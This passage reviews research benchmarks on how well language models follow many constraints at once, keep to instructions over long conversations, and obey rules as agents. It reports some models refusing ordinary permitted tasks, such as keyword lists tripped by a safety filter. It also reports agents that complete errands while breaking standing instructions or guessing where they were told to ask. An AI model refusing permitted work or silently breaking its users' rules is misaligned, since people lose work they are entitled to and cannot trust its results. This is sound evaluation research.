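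Programs also do all the scoring, which matters more as the number of constraints grows. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) scored the same answers with programs and with GPT-4o as a judge. On five-constraint prompts, the programs passed 57.4% of answers and the judge passed 81.5%. With more constraints, the programs passed 21.3% and the judge 65.7%, so a study that relied on this judge would have missed most of the decline.

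In CSE, the average constraint-level pass rate was 70.7% when a prompt had one constraint, 40.7% when it had eight and 29.2% when it had 12. A simple formula fits these rates:

constraint-level pass rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

Each added constraint thus cuts the rate for every constraint by about 8% of its value. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to 12 with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The task-level pass rate fell much faster, from 70.7% to 5.7% at eight constraints and 1.4% at 12. It closely follows e^(−0.376*k*) + 0.003, so each added constraint removes nearly a third of the remaining successes.

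The models behind these averages differ widely. In this table, the second column gives the smallest number of constraints at which a model passed fewer than half its prompts. The decay factor, fitted over one to eight constraints, is the share of its constraint-level rate that a model keeps with each added constraint.

| Model | Below half at | Constraints met, one per prompt (%) | Constraints met, eight per prompt (%) | Decay factor |
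|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 98.4 | 80.2 | 0.973 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | 78.9 | 66.3 | 0.977 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 90.5 | 30.2 | 0.863 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 80.3 | 50.2 | 0.944 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 | 78.1 | 53.8 | 0.943 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 3 | 77.6 | 24.5 | 0.859 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 80.8 | 12.1 | 0.721 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 68.4 | 23.3 | 0.869 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 64.3 | 45.9 | 0.951 |
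| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 65.1 | 42.7 | 0.935 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 2 | 56.8 | 44.0 | 0.956 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | 62.4 | 43.0 | 0.947 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 | 56.2 | 41.2 | 0.953 |
| Grok 4.1 | 2 | 54.9 | 40.3 | 0.948 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 48.4 | 14.7 | 0.769 |

Some of the low figures reflect a limit on output length. Most models had a budget of 4,096 output tokens, which for a reasoning model has to hold both its reasoning and its answer. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second with a budget of 16,384 tokens but tenth with 4,096. When Vasileva later ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with a bigger budget, the point at which it fell below half moved from three constraints to five, and its decay factor rose from 0.730 to 0.877. Gemini 3.1 Pro put its answer inside the required tags only 47% of the time. Otherwise the program scored the whole reply, including any reasoning in it, so the model's drop from 90.5% to 30.2%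 is weak evidence that it can't combine constraints.

Refusals lower some scores too. They made up about half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on solvable prompts, and 17% of GPT-5.5's. The scoring programs also make mistakes. In an earlier version of the test, a model could write an essay without the letter "j" but fail for adding a note that it had avoided "j". Scoring only the text inside the tags fixed that. Vasileva left one known fault in place. In a puzzle about ordering items, about 27% of the sampled failures were correct answers in a format the program couldn't read.

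These problems affect GPT-5.5 less than most models, since it scored best at every constraint count and refused less often than its predecessors. Its result is probably the most informative in the table. It met a single constraint 98% of the time but still failed more than half of its seven-constraint prompts.

### Which constraints give way first

As constraints were added, pass rates fell about twice as fast, relative to where they started, for constraints on a text's shape, such as its number of sentences or paragraphs, as for those on particular words and letters. Models met the sentence-count constraint essentially every time when it was the only one, but only 54% of the time over prompts of all lengths. The pass rate for the paragraph constraint fell from about 100% to 40%, while the rate for a ban on one word fell only from 98% to 90%.

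Vasileva's explanation is that a word ban matters only at the few points where the word might come up, while a sentence count needs tracking to the end of the answer. Constraints with the widest gap between partial and full credit tended to decay fastest (the gap and the slope had a correlation of −0.58), which supports this explanation. But a ban on a letter doesn't fit it, because the ban applies to every word the model writes and has one of the widest gaps, 49 points, yet its pass rate with eight or more constraints was still 95% of its rate alone. When models broke the letter ban, 71% of the first violations came in the opening fifth of the answer, which is hard to reconcile with attention weakening as the text goes on.

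Another possibility is that shape constraints make each other harder to satisfy. An acrostic, alternating sentence lengths and a fixed sentence count all restrict the same few sentences, so each one leaves fewer ways to meet the others, though a solution still exists. A forbidden word, by contrast, leaves nearly all of those ways available.

If the same holds outside the benchmark, a model is most likely to follow the manager's bans on "unfortunately" and the contractor's name, and most likely to break the word limit. But the manager allowed a range of 30 words, which is much easier to hit than the exact counts in CSE.

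The unsolvable prompts give some idea of which requirements models drop when they cannot meet them all. When a prompt banned a letter and also required words containing it, models included the required words in 73% to 100% of cases and obeyed the ban in at most 7%. But when a prompt banned digits and also required numbers written in digits, models obeyed the ban in 84% to 91% of cases.

### Constraints spread over a conversation

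CSE puts every constraint in one message, but people often add them over several messages. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations in which the user states constraints at different points and the final reply has to meet all of them. The earlier replies are the same for every model, and only the final one is scored.

The benchmark has two parts. The verifiable split has 1,245 conversations of four to ten user turns, each with one to three checkable constraints from IFBench. In one conversation, the user asks for a poem and later adds that each sentence must begin with the last word of the previous one. Claude Opus 4.6 got two of the three links right, but the checking program failed the response because a sentence ending in "sea" was followed by one beginning with "Sea-light". The rubric split has 1,471 tasks modelled on AdvancedIF, each with up to 20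 yes/no criteria, mostly about things such as tone, persona and scope. In one task, the system prompt limits the assistant's knowledge of social media to early 2023 and requires it to admit this. When asked what was popular in June 2024, Gemini 3.1 Pro offered "the absolute latest playbook" without mentioning the limit.

To make sure every task had a solution, Xu and colleagues had a strong model attempt each one up to eight times and kept only the tasks where at least one attempt met every constraint. The model was GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 for the verifiable split and Claude Opus 4.6 for the rubric split.

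These are the task-level pass rates for seven of the models and the average across all 14 models. The rubric figures are averages of three judges' verdicts.

| Model | One constraint | Two | Three | Verifiable split | Rubric split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3 | 42.5 | 31.6 | 48.4 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.3 | 32.4 | 22.8 | 36.2 | 70.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7 | 27.6 | 15.3 | 31.5 | 76.5 |
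| Qwen3.6 27B | 38.6 | 23.9 | 13.5 | 28.8 | 64.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.5 | 19.5 | 10.2 | 26.2 | 71.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.5 | 14.4 | 7.0 | 18.2 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 11.9 | 55.4 |
| Average of 14 | 33.4 | 20.5 | 12.5 | 25.1 | 64.5 |

Models met 90.6% of the rubric criteria but only 37.5% of the checkable constraints. IFBench's constraints are deliberately odd, while the rubric criteria are closer to what people ask for, so this gap doesn't show that tone is easier than format in general. The rubric tasks show the effect of the number of requirements more clearly. The average pass rate was 75.7% for tasks with one to three criteria and 28.3% for those with 15 to 20, although models met at least 84% of the criteria in every size group.

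The constraint-level rate on the verifiable split also did not fall as constraints were added. It was 33.4% for tasks with one constraint, about 40% with two and 38% with three. CSE's formula would predict a drop of about 15% between one constraint and three, but the filter may have hidden it. A task with three hard constraints is less likely to pass the eight-attempt filter than a task with one, so the remaining tasks with more constraints probably contain easier ones. If so, ComplexIF understates how much each added constraint lowers the rate.

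The filter may also have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which leads the rubric split. Opus wrote those tasks and their criteria, and the filter kept only tasks that Opus had solved at least once. Opus was also one of the three judges, but it came first under the other two as well, so leniency towards its own answers can't explain its lead.

Conversation length made no detectable difference. Between four and ten turns, the share of models that solved a task rose by 0.53 points per turn (standard error 0.46). Models also met constraints from the opening message as often as those given just before the final answer. Carried-over instructions had looked like the hardest kind in AdvancedIF, but it used prompts that a model had already failed, which may have overstated the difficulty. ComplexIF may understate it. In the poem conversation, the earlier replies already obey the rules, so the model has a correct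 pattern to copy. Its conversations are also short, and SEQUOR found that accuracy drops over 50 turns.

The choice of judge affected the scores much more than the rankings. For the same answers, the average pass rate was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, 64.3% with GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% with GPT-5.5, but all three ranked the models almost identically (correlations of at least 0.97). Any two judges agreed on 93% to 95% of the criteria that needed a judge, though they would have agreed on about 85% by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect). These rubric scores are therefore good for ranking models, but a single verdict is unreliable, and so is a claim that a model passes 65% of tasks rather than 60%.

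### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva describes the failures in CSE as nearly independent. If they were independent, and if the average success rate were the right one to use, the rate of meeting all eight constraints would be 0.407⁸, or 0.08%. The observed rate was 5.7%, about 75 times higher.

Part of the difference comes from averaging over unequal models. Suppose one model meets 80% of constraints and another meets none. Their average is 40%, and 0.4⁸ is 0.07%. But the first model meets every constraint on 0.8⁸, or 17%, of its prompts, so the pair's average pass rate is 8.4%. When models differ, averaging *p*ᵏ gives a larger number than averaging *p* first and then raising the result to the power *k*, because a few high values contribute nearly all the joint successes. Raising each CSE model's own rate to the eighth power and then averaging gives 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 accounts for three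 quarters of that.

Prompts are unequal too. If a model meets 90% of constraints in half of its prompts and 30% in the other half, its average is 60%, which predicts 1.7% joint success at eight. It would really pass 43% of the easy prompts and almost none of the hard ones, for an average of about 22%. ComplexIF shows how wide the spread can be. Of 1,168 verifiable tasks, none of the 14 models solved 36%, and all of them solved 4%. (Differences within a single prompt work the other way. Rates of 0.9 and 0.3 multiply to 0.27, while two constraints at 0.6 give 0.36.)

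Failures within an answer are also correlated. A model that writes six sentences instead of five fails both the sentence count and a five-letter acrostic. A refusal or an answer cut off by the token limit can fail nearly every constraint. Vasileva measured this with φ, a correlation for yes/no outcomes that is 0 when two constraints fail independently and 1 when they always pass or fail together. Across 601 pairs of constraint types, the mean φ was 0.067, and only about three pairs came near 0.5, including the acrostic with the sentence count.

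A correlation of 0.067 has a negligible effect with two constraints but a larger one with eight, because eight constraints make 28 pairs. In a beta-binomial model, a standard way to represent correlated outcomes, eight constraints that each have a pass rate of 0.407 and share that correlation all succeed together 0.48% of the time. That is still rare, but it is six times the rate if the constraints were independent.

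Joint success still exceeds the simple formula's prediction when each model is considered separately, which removes the effect of averaging over models. GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of constraints in six-constraint prompts. The formula predicts that it would meet all six in 40% of prompts, but it did so in at least half. Claude Opus 4.7 met 80.2% of constraints in five-constraint prompts, which predicts a 33% pass rate, and it also passed at least half. In ComplexIF, Claude Opus 4.6 met 42.3% of constraints in three-constraint tasks. The formula cubes that rate to predict a 7.6% pass rate, but the model passed 15.3%. All 14 models exceeded the prediction, by an average of three percentage points with two constraints and six with three. Xu and colleagues attribute this to some tasks in which every constraint is hard to meet.

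A comparison within CSE can't settle the matter. With only one constraint, joint success is 26 points above the rate predicted by assuming independence. A single constraint has nothing to be correlated with, so the gap must come from the prediction. The prediction apparently uses each constraint type's pass rate over prompts of all lengths, which makes it too low for short prompts.

Harada and colleagues had tested the multiplication more directly in 2025, on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They took 216 writing tasks and gave each one in versions with one to ten constraints, so that only the number changed. They did the same for 500 programming problems with one to six rules of style. They then tried to predict how often a model would satisfy everything:

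| Method of prediction | Average error, ten writing constraints | Average error, six coding constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the rates for constraints given alone | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Multiply the rates for constraints given in lists of that length | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Beta-binomial model | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Logistic curve using only the number of constraints | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Multiplication predicts well only with the right rates. An error of 0.34 could mean predicting a 55% pass rate for a model that actually passes 21%. The small errors should be read with some caution because many models passed few of the longest prompts, and when pass rates are near zero, even a poor prediction can't miss by much.

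The last method assumes that the log-odds of full success, log(P / (1 − P)), fall in a straight line as constraints are added. It needed about 500 test answers for the writing tasks and 300 for the coding tasks. It is less reliable for prompts with more constraints than those used to fit it. Its error in predicting the success rate at ten writing constraints was 0.15 when it was fitted on up to five constraints, and 0.03 when it was fitted on up to nine. A company that wants to know how a model will handle its ten house rules should therefore test about ten rules together rather than one at a time.

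In CSE, a constraint's average pass rate falls from 70.7% alone to 40.7% in a list with others, which suggests that constraints interfere with one another. Vasileva concludes that they mostly don't, because so few pairs are negatively correlated. But φ compares two constraints when both are already in the prompt, so it can't detect whether one has made the other harder across all responses.

Harada and colleagues found an extreme case in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines of code under the length limit 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when there were five more. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 99% to 20%. One of the added rules was to include the text of a software licence, whose long lines may have caused the drops. The models' ability to write working code hardly changed as the rules accumulated.

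### Thinking, planning and trying again

Each constraint multiplies the probability of joint success by *p*, so a small gain in *p* has a large effect when there are many constraints. With eight constraints, raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.95 raises joint success from 43% to 66%.

In ComplexIF, thinking mode raised the pass rate on the verifiable split from 22.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.5 27B and from 16.0% to 28.0% for Qwen3.5 9B. GPT-OSS 120B, whose reasoning can't be turned off, went from 12.7% at low effort to 23.1% at high effort. Increasing the size of Qwen3.5 from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters added only about seven points. Thinking made the Qwen models' output around eight times longer, at 5,300 to 6,100 tokens per answer.

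These results also affect how to read the main ComplexIF table, where the Claude and Gemini models ran with thinking on and the open models, except GPT-OSS, ran with it off. With thinking on, Qwen3.5 27B would have beaten Claude Opus 4.6's 31.5%. Thinking was off for those open models because, at the fixed, non-random setting they used, Qwen3.5 9B with thinking on got stuck in repetition on 73% of tasks and never answered.

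Telling a model to plan first made no difference in CSE. Vasileva asked three models to write a plan before answering and compared this with a run that had the same token budget but didn't ask for a plan. With eight constraints, the fitted constraint-level rate was 64% in both cases. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote the plan every time, so skipped plans can't explain the result for them. These models may already plan when it helps, or a plan may not prevent the kind of error that makes an exact count wrong. The contrast with thinking mode suggests that room to draft and check matters more than a plan, but the two studies used different models and constraints.

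Having each model check and revise its own answer once raised the task-level pass rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but left it unchanged for Claude Opus 4.7. The weakest of the three gained the most, perhaps because it had more careless errors to fix.

Five fresh attempts helped more, but much less than they would if each attempt were an independent chance. If a model passes a prompt with probability P, the chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts passes is

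1 − (1 − P)ᴺ

With P = 0.3 and five attempts, this is 83%, a gain of 53 points. For GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, the formula predicted gains of 51 to 54 points at best, but the observed gains were 22 to 24. The five answers nearly always differed, but they tended to fail on the same prompts. If a model always passed the same 30% of prompts and always failed the rest, extra attempts would gain nothing. The observed results seem to lie between that case and fully independent attempts. Because success is uneven across prompts, retries help less than the formula predicts, and joint success is more common than *p*ᵏ.

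Both remedies let a model handle one or two more constraints before its success rate falls below half. Retries also require picking out the answer that passed. A program can do this for a word count, but checking the manager's calm tone would take a reader or a judge, and the judge could be wrong.

### Seven constraints and five thousand keywords

Other tests appear to show that models can follow far more than seven instructions. For the IFScale benchmark, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025, *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 given words, such as "accountability". The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 98.4% of the words when given 100 and 68.9% when given 500.

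The decline took different forms. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 were nearly perfect up to about 150 words before they weakened. GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and small models such as Llama 4 Scout collapsed early, falling to 54% at 50 words. At around 150 to 200 words, most models missed more words from the end of the list than from the beginning. (CSE shuffled its much shorter lists and found almost no effect of position.)

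*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) reports a rerun with newer models, which soon reached the top of the scale. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI applications, had to enlarge the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find their limits. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began omitting words at about 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 included about half by 5,000. GPT-5.5 still fails most of its seven-constraint prompts in CSE.

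Part of the answer is that these scores give the percentage of individual constraints met. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words omits 50 and fails under CSE's rule. If misses were independent, a model would have to omit no more than about one word in 7,200 to have an even chance of including all 5,000. In the older result, with 100 required words, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have produced a complete report about one time in five if its misses were independent.

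IFScale was also more lenient than CSE. Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked for a new report when a model refused, returned a bare list of words or wrote something incoherent, whereas CSE counts a model's own refusals as failures.

Scoring is only part of the explanation. Arize reports that current models reach 100% at 500 words, a list 70 times longer than the one on which GPT-5.5 fails in CSE. The larger difference is in what the model has to keep track of.

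The model can copy a required word from the prompt and put it anywhere in the report. Once the word is there, the requirement stays met whatever the model writes next. If the model leaves "logistics" out of one section, it can include it in the next. The model can handle each required word separately, because the words hardly interfere with each other. The report can get longer, and one sentence can hold several of them.

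CSE's harder constraints aren't settled until the answer ends. If an answer must have exactly 50 words, every word added to meet another requirement changes the count. If it also needs five sentences of increasing length, with no word used twice, then fixing one sentence can break the total, the order and the rule against repeats. The model writes from left to right and can't go back to fix a sentence in its final answer. CSE also includes required words among its constraints, and the results for these are much as IFScale would suggest. Models included them 98% of the time when they were the only constraint and 80% of the time over prompts of all lengths, one of the highest rates of any constraint type.

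Even when each requirement is only to include a keyword, a long enough list makes it hard to write a coherent report. With 500 keywords, o3 wrote reports of about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be a keyword, and a judge found the reports less coherent. In the rerun, GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway through a very long list, with a note that it couldn't include everything in a readable report. Arize rightly counts this as a failure, though the explanation was reasonable. Beyond 5,000 keywords, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used its whole token budget on reasoning and produced little or no report. Claude Opus 4.7 refused many lists because combinations of words triggered a safety filter, even after Arize had removed the words that looked dangerous.

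Arize concludes that developers can now put 2,000 instructions in one file and expect a model to keep track of them. That may be right for names to mention or topics to cover, and it would be a great improvement on 2025. But Arize admits that a keyword test is only a proxy. Instructions in such files often take the form "if the user says X, do Y", and a keyword test doesn't measure whether a model can recognise when such a rule applies.

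## Keeping to an instruction through a long conversation or task

A rule in an instruction file may matter only once, an hour into the work. Other rules, such as a ban on naming contractors, apply to every reply. Both kinds must persist, meaning the user gives them once and the model still follows them many messages or steps later.

Suppose the building manager starts a conversation with "In anything you write for tenants, never name a contractor" and keeps using it for a month. The model might follow the rule in eight notices and then name the electrician in the ninth. It might treat a later request to "include all the details from the work order" as permission to name the plumber. Or it might apply the rule where it doesn't belong and leave the plumber's name out of a thank-you letter to the plumber.

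A later message should sometimes override an earlier instruction. If the manager writes "Name the plumber this time, because tenants will have to open the door", the model should do so, then return to the rule for the next notice. Most tests record only whether a reply broke a rule, so they can't easily show whether the model forgot the rule or wrongly treated a later message as overriding it. A model that seems to have forgotten a rule may still have the information, since the models in Kruthof's experiment could restate constraints that their proposals had just broken.

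### Ten turns and fifty

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 273 conversations of up to ten turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. The model has to answer the last message. In 69 of the conversations, the user sets a rule in the first message for everything that follows. One user, planning a children's film festival, rules out films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18 and later asks for historical films. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to the rule in 59% of these conversations and GPT-4o in 14%. The researchers had kept only conversations on which at least three of six leading models failed, and these two were among the six, so the scores are weak evidence about ordinary use.

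Another part of the benchmark covers repeated editing. A user changes a schedule several times, then asks for a further change to an earlier version, and the model must work out which of the previous instructions still apply. This has been harder to improve than keeping to a rule from the first message. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) reports an average of about 38.5% on editing, with a best score of 57.5%. Gupta and Siegel had changed the judge and revised 54 tasks, so these scores aren't strictly comparable with those from 2025. They also wondered whether overall scores had reached a soft ceiling at about 66%. By April 2026, three models on Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* leaderboard had scored above that, the highest being Muse Spark with 75.5%.

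*SEQUOR* uses 1,400 much longer conversations, each with 50 turns, in which a simulated user asks questions that fit one person's day. The rules, such as "Don't use the word 'and'" and "All responses must be snarky", come from real chats. The researchers kept only rules that models usually break unless told to follow them, so a model that slips back into its normal style will usually fail. A reply passes only if it meets every rule in force at that turn.

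The table shows how many percentage points the pass rate fell between the first and fiftieth turns for six of the 11 models.

| Model | One rule throughout | Three rules throughout | Rule replaced every ten turns | Rules added every ten turns, up to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4.5 | 16.5 | 9.3 | 40.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 10.5 | 24.4 | 11.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 16.0 | 33.0 | 7.5 | 50.0 |
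| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0 | 44.5 | 18.0 | 72.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 35.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 | 59.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.5 | 62.0 | 44.5 | 93.5 |
| Average of 11 | 26.1 | 37.5 | 22.7 | 65.4 |

The last column exaggerates the effect of length, because those conversations start with one rule and end with three. But after the third rule was added, models also did worse than in conversations that had three rules from the beginning. Users therefore seem to get worse results when they add rules one at a time than when they state them together.

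In the conversations with replaced rules, the average pass rate returned to about its first-turn level each time the user cancelled the old rule and gave a new one, even at turn 41. So a long conversation does not stop a model from following a fresh instruction. But by turn 50 the rate had fallen by 22.7 points, nearly as much in nine turns as it fell over 49 turns with a single rule. Perhaps the models were returning to patterns from their 40 earlier replies, which they wrote under other rules. The test can't show whether models also kept applying cancelled rules, because the judge checked only the current ones.

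Some models may have lost the rule because the test dropped the oldest messages when a conversation outgrew the amount of text the model could take in, but this can't be the main cause of the decline. GPT-OSS 120B had the longest conversations, at 95,000 tokens on average. Its score still fell by 41 points in a further set of conversations, which mixed additions and replacements, even though the current rules were never more than 15 turns old. Errors by the judge can't explain the decline either. The judge wrongly failed about 11.5% of compliant answers in a trial, but it saw each answer without the conversation, so it should not have been harsher at turn 50.

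### Why shorter tests find no decline

Xu and colleagues found no effect of length between four and ten turns, and Sirdeshmukh and colleagues saw no trend up to ten, partly because ten turns is short. If Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost its 10.5 points evenly over the conversation, it would lose about 1.3 points between turns four and ten, too little for either test to detect. At the average rate for all 11 models, the loss would be about three points. Xu and colleagues might have noticed that, but the models they tested were generally stronger.

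The source of the earlier replies probably matters too. Both of the shorter tests supply the conversation and score only the last answer. In *SEQUOR*, every model continues from its own replies, so a lapse at turn 12 becomes an example of how to answer at turn 13. Nobody has isolated this effect by giving the same models both kinds of history at the same length. It would fit the results, though, and if it is real, tests with ready-made histories understate how quickly a model can stop following an instruction in a real conversation.

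*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvolIF, a benchmark of 150 conversations in which the user changes topic, returns to old topics, and adds, alters or drops constraints. Each conversation continues until the model fails three turns in a row, on the assumption that a real user would then give up. GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average and got 14.1 of them entirely right. Gemini 3 Pro lasted 16.4 turns and got 11.4 right, and Llama 4 Maverick lasted 8.1 and got 3.9 right.

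GPT-5 therefore failed 27% of its turns. If each turn had the same independent chance of failure *q*, the average number of turns before three failures in a row would be

(1 − *q*³) / ((1 − *q*)*q*³)

With *q* = 0.27, this is about 68 turns, far more than GPT-5 lasted, so GPT-5's failures must come in runs. After a failed turn, it got the next one right only 29% of the time. Jia and colleagues see this as a lack of resilience. That may be too harsh, because every conversation ends with three failures under their stopping rule, and because a constraint the model can't meet often stays in force for the next turn.

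They also found that many conversations ended around turns 4 and 11, which they interpret as limits on how much the models can keep track of. The stopping rule at least partly explains the endings around turn 4, since a model that fails from the start is stopped at turn 3, but it doesn't explain those around turn 11.

### The order of the constraints

The order in which a user gives constraints can also affect whether the model keeps to them. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, wrote 2,000 instructions with seven constraints each and put each one in 12 different orders. They measured how hard each type of constraint was by how often models met it, then scored each order by

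(*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

where *n* is the number of constraints, *C* is the number of pairs in which the harder constraint comes first, and *D* is the number in which the easier one does. The score is 1 when the constraints run from hardest to easiest and −1 when they run the other way.

When the request and all its constraints came in one message, Llama 3 8B met 61.0% of the constraints if the hardest came first and 53.3% if the easiest came first. The gap was larger when the user made the request first and added the constraints in later messages. It was then about 25 points for Llama 3 8B and 70B, and about ten for the other models.

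The results for each type of constraint suggest why. Llama 3 8B met length limits 27.5% of the time when all the constraints came in one message, and 62.6% when the same list came over several messages, easiest first. Length was one of the hardest types, so it tended to come late. Constraints on content tended to come early, and their pass rate fell from 81.2% to 16.6%. The model seems to have rewritten its answer to meet the newest constraint and broken older ones in the process. For example, the manager might ask for a shorter notice and get one of the right length that no longer offers bottled water.

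These were small or older models, and newer tests give conflicting results on whether the order of constraints matters within a single message. Vasileva found that a constraint's position explained less than 0.1% of the variation in pass rates among prompts with the same number of constraints. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, however, Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models were better at following constraints near the top of a list, while Claude and Gemini models were better with those near the end. If order affects models in opposite ways, averaging their results could hide the effect. A user who has added several constraints over a conversation would probably gain more by restating them all in the last message than by finding the best order.

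### System prompts and conflicting messages

The rules in a company's system prompt should hold for every customer. Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026), in *The Instruction Gap*, tested 13 models on 600 questions from business use. The model played one of five roles, such as an IT support agent, and had to answer from documents supplied with the question. Each role came with rules about scope, format, tone and procedure. GPT-5 had the fewest violations, with 660 (1.1 per answer), and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the most, with 1,330 (2.2 per answer).

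Accuracy was a poor guide to compliance. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini gave correct answers at almost the same rate, 87% and 86%, but GPT-4.1 had 782 violations and GPT-4.1-mini had 1,077. Tripathi and colleagues work for Yellow.ai, which has its own interest in business chatbots, and their judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, was also one of the models tested. Its third-place ranking is therefore somewhat doubtful, but bias towards its own answers wouldn't explain the large differences among the other models.

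The rules in a system prompt may also conflict with the user's request. Developers often want models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks text that the model reads while working. According to *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on conversations, the IHEval benchmark tests whether models follow such a ranking across system messages, user messages, conversation history and the output of software tools.

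*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested which of two conflicting instructions models follow when they haven't been told which takes priority, using 32 coding tasks with one contradiction in each. When the user contradicted the system prompt, Gemini 3 Pro followed the system prompt 60.4% of the time and Doubao-Seed-1.8 36.0%, with the other six models in between. The models were more consistent when project documents conflicted with either source, following the system prompt over the documents in 61% to 94% of cases and the user over the documents in 67% to 96%.

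The test had too few tasks to rank the models reliably. But none of the eight came close to always putting the system prompt above the user, so a company can't assume that a model will keep following its rules when a customer objects. Whether the model should do so depends on the rule. Some of the conflicts were about emoji or length, where a model could reasonably let the user change the house style, and others were about safety. If the manager's firm had a system prompt that required formal language and banned promises of compensation, the manager might fairly ask for a friendlier notice but not for a promise to pay tenants. A single percentage for both kinds of conflict doesn't show whether a model can tell them apart.

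### Agents that finish the job and break a rule

An agent may take dozens of steps after a single request, but most tests of agents check only the result, so an agent can pass while breaking rules about how to do the work. The main part of *OCTOBENCH* was designed to catch this in programming. Its 217 tasks include rules from the user, the system prompt, project files and other sources, with no deliberate conflicts between the rules. Three judge models read a record of everything the agent did and answer about 33 yes/no questions per task.

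The eight models passed 80% to 86% of the individual checks but only 10% to 28% of the whole tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on both measures. As in CSE and ComplexIF, the models passed more whole tasks than they would have if failures on individual checks were independent.

With so many checks, even rare errors by the judges would noticeably lower the share of tasks recorded as having no violations. Human auditors found slightly under 5% of the checks ambiguous or otherwise faulty, which could mean one or two in a typical task. The best model's true share is probably higher than 28%, though it would take a lot of error for the true figure to be reassuring.

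Rules in skill files, which tell an agent how to do a particular kind of job, were the hardest to follow. Claude Opus 4.5 followed all of them in 58% of cases and MiniMax-M2.1 in 12%. Models did much better with rules from saved memory. Results also depended on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and surrounding instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 16.7% of tasks in the Claude Code scaffold and 4.4% in Kilo.

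Most of the models passed fewer tasks as the number of turns increased, while Claude Opus 4.5 held steady. This is weaker evidence about length than SEQUOR's, because harder tasks tend to take more turns. Ding and colleagues also told four models which checks they had failed and let them try again. The share of tasks with no violation rose by 7 to 17 points, but none of the four reached 50%, so some of the original failures were oversights that a reminder could fix, but many were not.

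In November, *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as agents on office and household errands, using simulated versions of 35 services such as Gmail and Slack. In one task, a user wants to reply to her husband's email and move a family dinner, and a standing instruction requires the agent to text him afterwards. An agent that moves the dinner but doesn't text him has done the errand and still broken the instruction. Twelve models attempted each task three times in each of five harnesses (roughly, scaffolds). The best combination, GPT-6 Astra with the OpenHands harness, succeeded in 70.0% of attempts.

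In the tasks with added instructions, 30.6% of failed attempts passed every check on the result and on the final report to the user, and failed only because the agent had broken an instruction. A test that checked only results would have counted these attempts as successes. People wrote these tasks so that a reference model could do the errand without the added instructions but would fail with them, which means the figure isn't an estimate of how often agents break rules in ordinary work.

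On average, agents most often broke three kinds of instruction:

- what to say in a response and how to present it
- when to ask for clarification and when to go ahead without it
- how to carry out the work, such as avoiding redundant tool calls

Rules about how to work may be hard because they apply at every step, and the reference solutions use a median of 17 tool calls. Even the best model in this category, GLM 5.2, broke 10.0% of the rules. A rule about order, such as texting the husband after sending the email, matters at only one or two points, and the best model on order rules, Gemini 3.8 Flash, broke 1.8% of them. Rules about the final response apply only once, but after all the other work, when the instruction is far back in the context.

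Asking for clarification tests whether an agent can recognise when a rule applies. In one group of tasks, the user had information that the services lacked, and the prompt told agents to ask for anything they couldn't find. In 29.5% of attempts, the agent finished without getting a reply from the user, and only 4.7% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 50.5% when the user had replied. GPT-6 Astra consulted the user in 96.2% of attempts and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 47.7%. Some agents guessed instead of asking, and others kept searching. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol made more than 150 tool calls looking for something only the user knew.

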